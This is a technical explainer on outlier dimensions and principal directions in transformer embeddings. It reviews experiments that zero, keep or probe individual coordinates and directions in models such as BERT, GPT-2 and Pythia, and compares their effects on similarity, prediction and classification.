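Whitening is normally reversible, so a linear classifier could in principle undo it by rescaling its weights. With limited training data, however, the classifier tends to rely on the strong directions first, because it can fit a large component with a small weight. Whitening removes this difference in scale, so a classifier with thousands of components can fit accidental patterns in directions that were originally weak. The losses suggest that high-variance directions tended to be the relevant ones in these models, even before fine-tuning.

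The largest losses probably also come from having too few sentences to estimate the weak directions. On a dataset of customer reviews, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 60.8%. The dataset has 3,777 sentences, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of each vector. When there are fewer points than dimensions, whitening ordinarily places all the points at exactly the same distance from one another, regardless of the texts' content. A positive review is then no closer to other positive reviews than to negative ones, so a classifier has almost nothing to generalise from. This loss therefore doesn't show which directions LLaMA uses.

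Z-scoring, which improved classification for Sajjad and colleagues, is milder than full whitening. It gives every coordinate the same variance but leaves the correlations between coordinates, so the embeddings can still vary much more in some directions than in others. The weakest principal directions therefore usually stay weak, and the classifier avoids the problem that full whitening creates.

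## Switching off single high-variance coordinates

Setting one coordinate of the embedding to zero is a simpler experiment than deleting a principal direction. In BERT-base, zeroing two of the 768 coordinates throughout the network halves the score on sentence similarity. In the last layer of XLNet, a model of similar size, one coordinate accounts for nearly all of the cosine similarity between tokens, yet zeroing it there hardly changes the model's predictions. The two 2021 papers that reported these results zeroed coordinates in different numbers of layers and measured different things, so the results do not necessarily contradict each other.

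### What counts as an outlier dimension

Researchers define outlier dimensions in several ways, which can pick out different coordinates. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* found that one outlier dimension is nearly enough for some classification tasks. It defines an outlier dimension as a coordinate whose variance is at least five times the average over all coordinates. In a vector of 768 numbers, a coordinate can meet this threshold with only 0.65% of the total variance. Across all the paper's fine-tuning runs, 62 different coordinates of BERT met it at least once.

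*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) identifies outlier coordinates by their typical size instead of their variance. It ranks the absolute values of all coordinates over all inputs and calls a coordinate an outlier if its median absolute value falls in the top 1%, so its value is extreme for at least half of the inputs.

A made-up example shows how the two rules can disagree. Suppose that 766 coordinates have a variance of 1 and the other two behave as follows:

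| Coordinate | Values | Variance | Outlier by variance | Outlier by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | close to 50 for every token | 1 | no | yes |
| B | 0 for 60% of tokens, 30 or −30 for the rest | 360 | yes | no |

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, PC1 is the axis of coordinate B. Centring removes coordinate A's large average, so A contributes almost nothing to the strong principal directions. Without centring, the leading eigenvector would point along A.

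A coordinate can have high variance without lying close to PC1. Its variance is the sum, over all principal directions, of each eigenvalue times the square of the coordinate's entry in that direction, so it can be large because of PC1 alone or because of several strong directions together. Conversely, PC1 could account for 90% of the total variance without producing any outlier dimensions if its entries were equal in all 768 coordinates, because it would then add the same variance to each.

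In real models, very large values and a dominant PC1 often occur together. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in models like it, just one or two principal directions account for 50–90% of the variance in the affected layers. In Llama-3-8B, the largest values are 30 to 40, and it takes hundreds of directions to account for the same share. Some of the largest values are massive activations, which occur at only a few tokens and so wouldn't count under the median rule. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, the five highest-variance coordinates together hold 19% of the variance on average, ranging from 4% to 31% across models.

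### Disabling 48 parameters in BERT

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) selected coordinates by the model's parameters rather than by its embeddings. Each BERT layer ends with layer normalization (LayerNorm), which rescales the numbers in a vector to mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies each coordinate by its own scaling factor and adds a bias. The researchers looked for coordinates whose scaling factor and bias were both at least three standard deviations from their averages in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such coordinates, 308 and 381.

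Setting a coordinate's scaling factor and bias to zero makes its output zero for every token. Doing this to two coordinates in all 12 layers changes 48 of BERT-base's 110 million parameters. The table gives the cross-entropy on hidden words in Wikipedia text.

| Model | Parameters zeroed | Unaltered | Outliers zeroed | Random coordinates zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.93 | 2.28 |
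| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 5.49 | 2.29 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

For BERT-base, the increase is equivalent to choosing among about 93 equally likely words instead of 10. RoBERTa also changed input words that were not masked, sometimes into nonsense.

The damage depends on the position of the zeroed parameters as well as their size. When Kovaleva and colleagues instead zeroed the 24 largest biases in BERT-base and their scaling factors, regardless of position, the loss rose to 3.42. Zeroing the 24 largest scaling factors and their biases raised it to 2.74. Both interventions change 48 parameters, but neither removes the same coordinate from every layer.

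Kovaleva and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT-base on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They zeroed the two coordinates either before or after fine-tuning.

| Task | Unaltered score | Change, zeroed after fine-tuning | Change, zeroed before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 88.8 | −44.1 | −1.6 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 56.8 | −32.3 | −2.9 |
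| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 84.1 | −27.9 | −1.4 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 92.5 | −20.8 | −1.7 |
| MRPC (paraphrase detection) | 87.2 | −8.6 | −1.1 |

Zeroing random pairs of coordinates after fine-tuning changed no score by more than 1.1 points, so the fine-tuned network depends on coordinates 308 and 381 in particular. But when those two are removed before fine-tuning, training recovers nearly all of the lost performance, which means BERT can store the information these tasks need elsewhere. Fine-tuning gives the model more opportunity to recover than refitting a readout does, because it adjusts the whole network.

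The two coordinates also matter for different tasks. Zeroing coordinate 308 alone lowers the STS-B score by 23.4 points and the CoLA score by 2.2, while zeroing 381 alone lowers STS-B by 4.4 and CoLA by 22.2.

### A few coordinates dominate cosine similarity

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, began from cosine similarity, which one can split into a contribution from each coordinate. For two vectors u and v, coordinate i contributes

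uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. The contributions add up to the cosine similarity. Averaging them over 500,000 random pairs of tokens shows which coordinates make unrelated tokens look alike.

A coordinate can raise every similarity by about the same amount without affecting which pairs are more similar than others. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the coordinates with the largest contributions, recomputed the similarities, and calculated how much of the variance in the original similarities the new ones explained (r²). An r² near 1 means the removal barely affected how pairs compare with one another.

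| Model and layer | Average cosine similarity | Share from the largest coordinate | r² without the top coordinate | r² without the top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| GloVe word vectors | 0.104 | 10.5% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

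In BERT and XLNet, a single coordinate determines both the high average similarity and most of the variation in similarity. In GPT-2, the largest coordinate mainly raises the average, and the next two produce most of the variation. No coordinate had nearly as much influence before transformers, as the GloVe figures show.

To test whether these coordinates also determine what the model predicts, the researchers zeroed one coordinate at a time in one of the last four layers. They measured the change in the predicted probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Coordinates that dominated cosine similarity often had more effect than ordinary ones, but far less than their share of the similarity would suggest. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing them barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT.

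The dominant coordinates respond strongly to full stops and to the first token of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first-position tokens have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for pairs of tokens elsewhere. Similarity scores therefore partly reflect punctuation and position.

Z-scoring the coordinates corrected for this better than deleting the top seven principal directions, as measured against human ratings of word similarity. Deletion usually helped, but in GPT-2's last layer only z-scoring brought a significant improvement, however many directions the researchers deleted. In RoBERTa's last layer, deleting only PC1 worked better than deleting all seven, possibly because some of the other six held useful information.

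### How both 2021 results can be right

Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed their coordinates in every layer, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one coordinate in one late layer. *BERT Busters* also shows how much the choice of layers matters, in a further experiment that zeroed coordinates 308 and 381 of BERT-base in only some of the 12 layers.

| Layers in which both coordinates are zero | Cross-entropy |
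|---|---|
| None | 2.30 |
| 1 only | 2.33 |
| 12 only | 2.40 |
| 11 and 12 | 2.67 |
| 9 to 12 | 2.81 |
| 7 to 12 | 2.87 |
| 1 to 12 | 4.53 |

Zeroing the coordinates only in the last layer does less than 5% of the damage of zeroing them in every layer. They matter mostly for computations inside the network, so an experiment on the last layer would miss most of their importance. A later layer may also partly restore a coordinate removed earlier. In this experiment, Kovaleva and colleagues left intact each BERT layer's other LayerNorm, which follows the attention step and also has unusually large or small parameters at both coordinates.

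The two papers use different measures too. Cosine similarity weights a coordinate by its size, but a large coordinate doesn't necessarily have much effect on predictions. In XLNet's last layer, the dominant coordinate averages 180 and the others average close to zero. Zeroing the dominant coordinate will leave the predictions almost unchanged if the output layer gives it a tiny weight, or if it adds about the same amount to every word's score. The papers also selected coordinates by different rules, so they may not have tested the same ones.

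Zeroing a coordinate in every layer can cause a large loss even if the coordinate held little information. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that large, fixed coordinates control the scale of the others. Normalization rescales each vector to a standard size, so a very large coordinate makes the rest smaller. If one coordinate's magnitude is 90% of the vector's length, the others together have a length of √(1 − 0.9²), or 44% of the total. Removing the large coordinate before normalization makes the normalized values of the others about 2.3 times larger, which could disrupt the following layers even though the information in those coordinates is intact.

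According to that paper, the network then suppresses the large coordinate itself with a small scaling factor. BERT's coordinate 381 may be an example, since it has the smallest of the 768 scaling factors in each of layers 4 to 9. Kovaleva and colleagues didn't test this explanation. One could test it by zeroing the coordinate and shrinking the others back to their usual size.

### The link with word frequency

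Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the BERT experiment with five fine-tuned copies per task and found similar drops in performance. MNLI accuracy, for example, fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. They then investigated what the two coordinates respond to.

In BERT's pre-trained layers, the size of each high-variance coordinate correlates with how often the token occurs in the training text, at up to about 0.5. Random coordinates show much weaker correlations. For coordinate 381, the correlation is highest in layers 4 to 6, where zeroing it also does the most damage. For coordinate 308, the correlation is strong in the early layers and weak in the late ones, but zeroing it hurts word prediction most in the late layers. Frequency may therefore explain why 381 matters better than it explains why 308 does.

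Zeroing both coordinates also disrupts attention. In many of BERT's attention patterns, most tokens attend to the same few very common ones, such as punctuation marks and the separator token [SEP]. In an example from layer 10, this pattern disappears without the two coordinates. Puccetti and colleagues hypothesize that the loss of focus on special tokens could explain the drop in task scores.

One experiment tested whether token frequencies cause the outliers by training three BERT-medium models from the same starting weights on differently prepared text. Each model was then fine-tuned on MNLI, and its outlier dimensions were zeroed one at a time.

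| Training text | Accuracy (%) | Most damaging outlier zeroed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| Separator after every 256 tokens | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| Separator after every sentence, many common words replaced by rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 |

Making common words rarer reduces the damage from 12.7 points to 2.4, which supports the frequency account. But replacing words at random also corrupts the text, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller effect could come partly from a worse model. The second model is harder to explain, because its text has about a tenth as many separators, yet switching off its outlier does much more damage. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relies more heavily on the coordinate because it has only one important outlier.

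Evidence from other kinds of data is also mixed. Puccetti and colleagues found no outlier dimensions in a protein sequence model or a speech model, and attribute this to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. But they found two in a vision transformer, and zeroing both lowered accuracy on a 100-class image task from 92.5% to 84.9%. That model processes image patches and has no vocabulary, so word frequency can't be the only cause of outlier dimensions.

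### Outlier dimensions in the last layer of larger models

Macocco and colleagues studied eight decoders with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and scored its prediction of the next token. Using their median rule, they found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions among the 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates of each model's last layer, and set these outliers to zero.

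| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Accuracy, outliers zeroed (%) | Different tokens predicted, unaltered | Different tokens predicted, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 8,029 | 1,821 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 7,504 | 11,116 |
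| Llama-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 7,911 | 9,026 |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. Most of these outliers, unlike BERT's coordinates 308 and 381, are not outliers in earlier layers, which suggests that their role is specific to producing the output.

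Zeroing the outliers increases the variety of predicted tokens in every model except Stable-12B. Keeping only the outliers makes Pythia-12B predict just 195 different tokens, and it predicts "the" for about 15,000 of the 50,000 passages. It is still right 4.7% of the time, because "the" is often the next word. Keeping 36 random coordinates instead gives an accuracy below 0.1%.

These results led Macocco and colleagues to conclude that the outliers raise the scores of frequent words. The score of a possible next token t is the dot product of the final vector c with that token's row u_t in the unembedding matrix:

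score(t) = c₁u_t1 + c₂u_t2 + … + c_d u_td

A coordinate that is large for nearly every input will therefore raise the scores of the same tokens each time, those whose rows have large entries of the same sign in that coordinate. Entries in the outlier dimensions tend to correlate with word frequency much more strongly than entries in other coordinates. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* reports a related pattern, in which the strongest and weakest directions of the unembedding matrix affect the scores of frequent tokens much more than those of rare or randomly chosen ones.

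A word's score is a sum over coordinates, so one can calculate the outliers' contribution separately. When Pythia-12B predicts a word that its outliers make more likely, the 36 outliers contribute about as much to that word's score as the other 5,084 coordinates combined.

The outliers keep favouring "the" even when the model predicts a rarer word. Macocco and colleagues tested this with words that a model predicts equally often with and without its outliers, such as "States" in Pythia-12B. When the model predicts "States", the outliers add about 5 points to the score of "the", roughly as much as when it predicts "the". The model still predicts "States" because the other coordinates raise that word's score by more. Macocco and colleagues describe the outliers as acting like a constant term in favour of frequent words.

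The made-up scores below illustrate why removing such a term lowers accuracy. The correct word is "States" in the first passage and "the" in the second.

| Passage | Candidate | From the outliers | From the other coordinates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | States | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| First | the | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Second | the | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Second | its | 1 | 8 | 9 |

With the outliers, the correct word has the higher total in both passages. Without them, "States" still scores higher in the first passage, 12 to 3, but in the second "its" outscores the correct word, 8 to 6. The other coordinates were trained alongside a bonus for "the", so their scores alone are too low for common words.

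If this account is right, the outliers mostly supply the general knowledge that some words are much more common than others. They would add little about the particular passage, even though zeroing them lowers Qwen-14B's accuracy by 17.7 points. Setting each outlier to its average instead of zero would be a good test, because it would keep the constant bonus, but Macocco and colleagues report results only for zeroing. The outliers probably aren't entirely constant, since the values of many of them correlate with the frequency of the word the model predicts.

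The account fits five of the eight models. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outliers' contributions to the scores of favoured words nearly cancel, which explains why zeroing the outliers has so little effect. Stable-12B loses 19.2 points, more than any other model. Its outliers favour no particular words, and zeroing them makes its predictions less varied, so something other than a bonus for frequent words must explain the loss.

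Versions of Pythia-12B saved during training show that a model can favour common words without relying on outliers. After 500 training steps, the model already overused words such as "the" and "and", but it had only one outlier dimension, and zeroing that dimension had no effect on accuracy. By step 4,000 it had 38 outliers, but zeroing them lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The drop grew to 5.4 points by step 64,000 and 8.7 by the end of training. The model seems to have favoured common words by some other means at first, then gradually come to rely on the outliers.

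Puccetti and colleagues found the opposite effect in BERT, which predicts more frequent words when its outliers are zeroed. Macocco and colleagues point out that BERT is a different kind of model and that the two studies chose their outliers differently. The number of layers in which the outliers are zeroed may also matter. Puccetti and colleagues zeroed them throughout BERT, which damages the computations that identify the right word. A network with little usable information about the context may predict common words by default. Zeroing BERT's outliers only in the last layer would help separate these explanations.

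## How few directions are enough to solve a task

Zeroing a coordinate tests whether a model needs it. The reverse experiment keeps only one coordinate, or a few directions, and tests whether that is enough for the task. In fine-tuned GPT-2, one of the 768 coordinates classifies film reviews about as well as the whole embedding. But in many text embeddings, a random half of the coordinates is also nearly enough.

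### A threshold on one coordinate

In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff fine-tuned four encoders and four decoders on five GLUE tasks, each with two possible answers. The tasks are SST-2 (film reviews), MRPC (paraphrases), QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question), RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) and QQP (whether two Quora questions mean the same thing).

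After fine-tuning, they took 500 sentence embeddings from the training data, found the coordinate ρ with the highest variance, and computed its mean μ_ρ. They then classified each sentence x using only its value x_ρ in that coordinate:

label = 0 if x_ρ ≤ μ_ρ + ε

label = 1 if x_ρ > μ_ρ + ε

They tried every threshold ε from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5 and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the training data, swapping the two labels if that worked better. The scores below come from GLUE's validation data, which was not used to choose the coordinate or the threshold. The last column shows the drop in accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy (the relative loss), averaged over all five tasks.

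| Model | SST-2, full model (%) | SST-2, one coordinate (%) | QNLI, full model (%) | QNLI, one coordinate (%) | Average relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.77 | 91.69 | 87.80 | 85.90 | 2.85 |
| ALBERT | 91.90 | 84.32 | 91.28 | 88.16 | 6.12 |
| Pythia-160M | 89.25 | 86.64 | 85.41 | 82.87 | 7.48 |
| Pythia-410M | 94.53 | 92.19 | 91.41 | 91.41 | 11.44 |
| Pythia-70M | 87.30 | 72.62 | 80.14 | 62.93 | 12.58 |
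| BERT | 91.86 | 77.58 | 90.11 | 69.69 | 16.33 |
| DistilBERT | 90.14 | 54.39 | 86.48 | 66.12 | 19.12 |
| RoBERTa | 94.35 | 63.85 | 92.78 | 59.69 | 19.23 |

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff conclude that the top coordinate holds enough task knowledge to solve the task in GPT-2, ALBERT and the two larger Pythia models, but not in the other four models. They warn against generalising from one model to others, since earlier claims about outlier dimensions were based mostly on BERT and RoBERTa.

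The exact tie for Pythia-410M on QNLI is weaker evidence than it looks. All of that model's scores are multiples of 1/128, so they probably come from only 128 predictions. An accuracy of 91.41% would then mean 117 correct answers, with a standard error of about 2.5 points.

The spacing of the thresholds may also have lowered the encoders' accuracy slightly. BERT's top coordinate has an average variance of 4.87 after fine-tuning, or a standard deviation of about 2.2, so only nine of the 201 thresholds lie within one standard deviation of the mean. But the spacing can hardly explain a gap of 20 or 30 points.

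### Comparison with guessing

The 16% relative loss from using only BERT's top coordinate seems fairly small partly because always guessing the more common answer would also get more than half the questions right. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) lists how often each answer occurs in the GLUE validation data, which gives the accuracy of always guessing. Subtracting this accuracy from the scores of the full model and the single coordinate shows how much of the model's improvement over guessing the coordinate preserves.

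| Task | Always guessing the common answer (%) | GPT-2, one coordinate (%) | GPT-2, share of skill kept | BERT, one coordinate (%) | BERT, share of skill kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.9 | 91.69 | 100% | 77.58 | 65% |
| QNLI | 50.5 | 85.90 | 95% | 69.69 | 48% |
| QQP | 63.2 | 86.91 | 91% | 68.27 | 19% |
| RTE | 52.7 | 59.74 | 79% | 55.60 | 35% |
| MRPC | 68.4 | 74.08 | 54% | 76.04 | 47% |

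On average, GPT-2's coordinate keeps 84% of the full model's advantage over guessing, and BERT's keeps 43%. GPT-2's coordinate keeps most of the advantage on the three tasks where the full model does well. On MRPC it loses almost half, although the relative loss there is only 6%.

We can learn nothing about the coordinate from some of the smallest losses, because the full model had hardly learned the task. Pythia-70M loses 2.12% on RTE, but the full model scores 55.1%, just above the guesser's 52.7%. Pythia-160M's coordinate scores slightly below the guesser on both RTE (50.0%) and MRPC (68.3%).

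### Testing every coordinate

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff then applied the same rule to each coordinate of the embedding in turn. Coordinates with more variance generally classified better in nearly every model and task. The main exceptions were RTE and MRPC, where several models showed a weak relationship or none.

The coordinate with the most variance was often not the best one. On QNLI, BERT's fifth-largest outlier has a relative loss of 0.56%, compared with over 22% for the largest. RoBERTa's best coordinate on the same task scores 91.84%, compared with 59.69% for its highest-variance coordinate. BERT and RoBERTa therefore also have single coordinates that are nearly sufficient, but choosing by variance alone misses them.

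These best scores are probably too high on the smaller datasets. The study reports the maximum over all coordinates and doesn't describe using separate data to choose the best one, so luck on the validation data can determine which coordinate scores highest. On RTE's 277 validation examples, the accuracy of a classifier that guesses at random has a standard error of 3 points. The best of 768 independent random classifiers would score about 60% on average, and BERT's best coordinate scored 61.73%.

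The best coordinate beat the full model in seven cases. Five were on RTE and two were with Pythia-410M, so all seven involved small test samples. The QNLI results for BERT and RoBERTa are much more convincing because QNLI has 5,463 validation examples, so chance affects them much less.

Separating two classes along a coordinate increases its variance, so the link between variance and accuracy doesn't have to mean that coordinates hold more task information because their variance is high. Suppose two coordinates both have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. If the class averages are −2 and 2 in the first coordinate, its total variance is 5 and the best threshold is right 97.7% of the time. If they are −0.5 and 0.5 in the second, its total variance is 1.25 and the accuracy is 69.1%. Fine-tuning that pushes the classes apart would therefore raise both variance and accuracy.

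It is also unsurprising that one direction is enough at the end of a fine-tuned network. A linear classifier with two answers computes a single weighted sum w·x, so an embedding reduced to its component along w gives exactly the same predictions. More notably, in some models one coordinate can stand in for w, even though w could point in any direction. The test applies to the last layer, after the network has computed its answer, so it can't show where the model held the information it used to compute that answer.

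Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff found several coordinates that could each solve a task, so a coordinate that can solve a task alone isn't necessarily the only one that can. Deleting GPT-2's top coordinate and training a new classifier on the other 767 would show how much task information they contain, but the study doesn't include that test.

### Keeping a random half of the coordinates

If information is spread widely enough, almost any large part of the vector will pass a sufficiency test. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, tested this on six contrastively trained embedding models, with 14 retrieval and 12 classification datasets. They removed a random half of the coordinates, repeated this ten times, and averaged the results. For comparison, they used PCA to keep the half of the principal directions with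 the most variance. The table gives performance as a percentage of the full embeddings' performance.

| Model | Classification, random half | Classification, top half by PCA | Retrieval, random half | Retrieval, top half by PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 96.6 | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.4 |
| Contriever | 95.4 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 77.3 |
| E5-large | 97.7 | 99.8 | 95.9 | 90.6 |
| E5-Mistral | 98.2 | 100.4 | 99.6 | 100.6 |
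| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 97.4 | 99.5 | 94.6 | 99.3 |
| Sentence-T5 | 97.8 | 99.9 | 95.9 | 100.2 |

Classification loses less than 5% in every model. Retrieval usually loses only slightly more, though Contriever loses 12.7%. Keeping the high-variance half of the principal directions works slightly better than keeping a random half of the coordinates for classification, but clearly worse for retrieval in Contriever and E5-large. Either those two models need their low-variance directions to tell documents apart, or the principal directions, which were computed from 20,000 sentences in a different dataset, didn't suit the retrieval texts.

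Any half of a model's coordinates can be enough for a task even when no single coordinate is. Suppose a model has 1,024 coordinates, and each one independently scores a relevant document above an irrelevant one by a tenth of a standard deviation on average. One coordinate ranks the two documents correctly 54% of the time, any 512 together do so 98.8% of the time, and all 1,024 do so 99.93% of the time. In a collection with 5,000 irrelevant documents, the full vector would place about 3 of them above the relevant one, and half the vector would place about 59 above it. This may be why removing coordinates tends to harm retrieval more than classification.

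In this example, coordinates 1 to 512 and coordinates 513 to 1,024 are each nearly sufficient, so neither half is the only place that holds the information. Sufficiency tests therefore need a random control as much as removal tests do. The one-coordinate study is stronger than most on this point because it tested every coordinate and found that most low-variance ones did worse than the outliers.

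Takeshita and colleagues ruled out several possible causes of this robustness. As they trained BERT and T5 contrastively, the embeddings became more isotropic and their coordinates less correlated, but halving T5's embeddings reduced performance by about the same proportion throughout training. Removing outlier coordinates did no more harm than removing the same number of ordinary ones. In E5-Mistral it even helped, with a retrieval score of 0.651 after removing 32 outliers, compared with 0.626 after removing 32 other coordinates. Evidently, a model can do without an unusually large coordinate, even though such a coordinate can be sufficient by itself in another model.

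Their explanation is that many coordinates lower performance, so random removal discards harmful ones along with useful ones. In E5-large, 430 of the 1,024 coordinates each raised the average classification score when removed individually. But the score always stayed between 0.7140 and 0.7146, a range so small that many coordinates could look harmful by chance. The averaging in the example above would produce the same robustness even if no coordinates were harmful.

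Removing dimensions harms language models more when they generate text. Takeshita and colleagues removed half the dimensions of the last vector before the unembedding matrix in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen kept 99% of its score and Llama kept about 85%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell from about 76% to between 1% and 5% in both models. A worked solution can run to a hundred tokens or more, so even a small chance of error at each token adds up. If each token has a 99% chance of being right, a 100-token solution is free of errors only 37% of the time.

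SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, is a third case where scores need a baseline. Both models kept over 96% of their scores, but all four halved versions scored exactly 50.07. About half of the test's questions have no answer in the text, so a model would probably get this score by declining to answer every question.

### A few learned directions

Researchers can also search for the smallest set of directions that supports a task, instead of choosing directions by variance or at random. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) trained a linear map from each word's vector at a given layer to d numbers, and a small neural network that predicted a grammatical label from those numbers. They increased d until accuracy came within five points of the best result for that layer.

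In BERT, 4 to 10 dimensions were enough to identify a word's part of speech from among 45 options. Labelling the grammatical relation between two words took 5 or 6, and finding which word another depends on took 13 to 20. A control task, in which words were assigned arbitrary part-of-speech tags, usually needed 128 or 256 dimensions in layers above the input layer, so the small numbers reflect how BERT represents grammar and not just the probe's flexibility.

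Although a few directions were enough for the probe, it needed more than half of the original coordinates to stay within five points. Hernandez and Andreas found this by zeroing coordinates one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the least harm. They didn't retrain the probe after each step, so smaller sufficient sets may exist. Still, a part-of-speech direction in BERT seems to be a mixture of many coordinates, whereas a single coordinate is enough to solve SST-2 in fine-tuned GPT-2.

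They also tested whether BERT uses these directions. In the last layer, removing the three directions that distinguish verb forms made BERT worse at choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, but barely changed its choice of subject. Removing the four for nouns impaired its choice of subject and barely changed its choice of verb. This is stronger evidence than a probe's success with these few directions, because removing them also changes BERT's own predictions.

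The method uses labels, not variance, to find the directions, so a task that needs only ten dimensions could have them anywhere in the ranking of principal directions.

### Probes on the strongest principal directions

Training a probe on only the top k principal directions can show where in that ranking the information lies. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) used probes to separate rhetorical questions from genuine ones in Twitter and Reddit posts.

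The experiments used several language models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, whose vectors each contain thousands of numbers. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen rhetorical question scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance.

Trained classifiers using only the top 64 principal directions reached an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Twitter data and 0.8 to 0.85 on the Reddit data. Yao and colleagues also tested a simpler probe, whose direction is the difference between the average rhetorical vector and the average genuine one, and found that its results with 64 directions and with the full vector differed by less than 0.01 at every layer. They therefore used 64 directions for the trained classifiers too, but they don't report the same comparison for those.

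That step is risky because a difference-of-means probe gives little weight to low-variance directions anyway. It weights each direction by the distance between the two class averages along it. If the classes are equally common, the square of that distance can't exceed four times the variance along the direction.

Suppose the averages of two classes differ by 4 along a strong direction and by 0.2 along a weak one. Within each class, the standard deviation is 10 along the strong direction and 0.05 along the weak one. If the data are normally distributed, the strong direction alone classifies 58% of cases correctly and the weak one 98%. The difference-of-means probe weights the two directions by 4 and 0.2, so it also gets 58%, and removing the weak direction leaves its accuracy at 58%. A trained classifier could use the weak direction to reach about 98%, and would drop to 58% without it.

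A direction that works well may not be the only one that does. Probes trained on the Twitter and Reddit data each reached an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8 on the other dataset, but the cosine similarity between their directions was only about 0.2 to 0.4. The Reddit probe ranked questions that organise a long argument as the most rhetorical, while the Twitter probe ranked short exclamations such as "Wait, what?" highest.

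The number of principal directions that a probe needs varies with what it has to predict:

- In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the best accuracy for each of the main probe targets stays within a band of five points whether the probe uses 4 directions or 64.
- *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) studies models that read sequences produced by a random process with hidden states. A probe for the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states levels off at about 64 to 128 directions, and harder inference problems need more.
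- *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) predicts the gap between a model's confidence in an answer and whether the answer is right. The prediction is still improving at 100 directions, although three directions hold over 90% of the variance in the early layers.

A probe direction can also lie almost entirely outside the strongest directions. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports one in GPT-2 that has a cosine similarity of 0.002 to PC1 and only 3.7% of its squared length in the top ten principal directions. A random direction in 768 dimensions would have about 1.3%, so the probe direction still overlaps with the top ten slightly more than a random one would. *From Stories to Features* (2026) likewise finds that token representations vary more along concept directions than along random ones.

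*Concepts Whisper* (2026) finds that concept directions in 17 models tend towards the low-variance end, which seems to be the opposite result. But it ranks directions by their variance in the unembedding matrix, and a direction that ranks low there can have high variance among the embeddings.

### How much of the variance a truth direction holds

Probes are often trained to detect whether a statement is true, and truth's place in the variance ranking can change from one token to the next. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) uses pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. Subtracting one statement's vector from the other's removes most of what the two share, so truth should be among the strongest directions in the differences.

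In Llama-2-7B, the top principal direction of the differences identified the true statement about cities 99% of the time at the word that makes the statement true or false, but only 51% of the time at the full stop that followed. Another probing method still scored 98% at the full stop, so the information was present there but no longer in the top direction.

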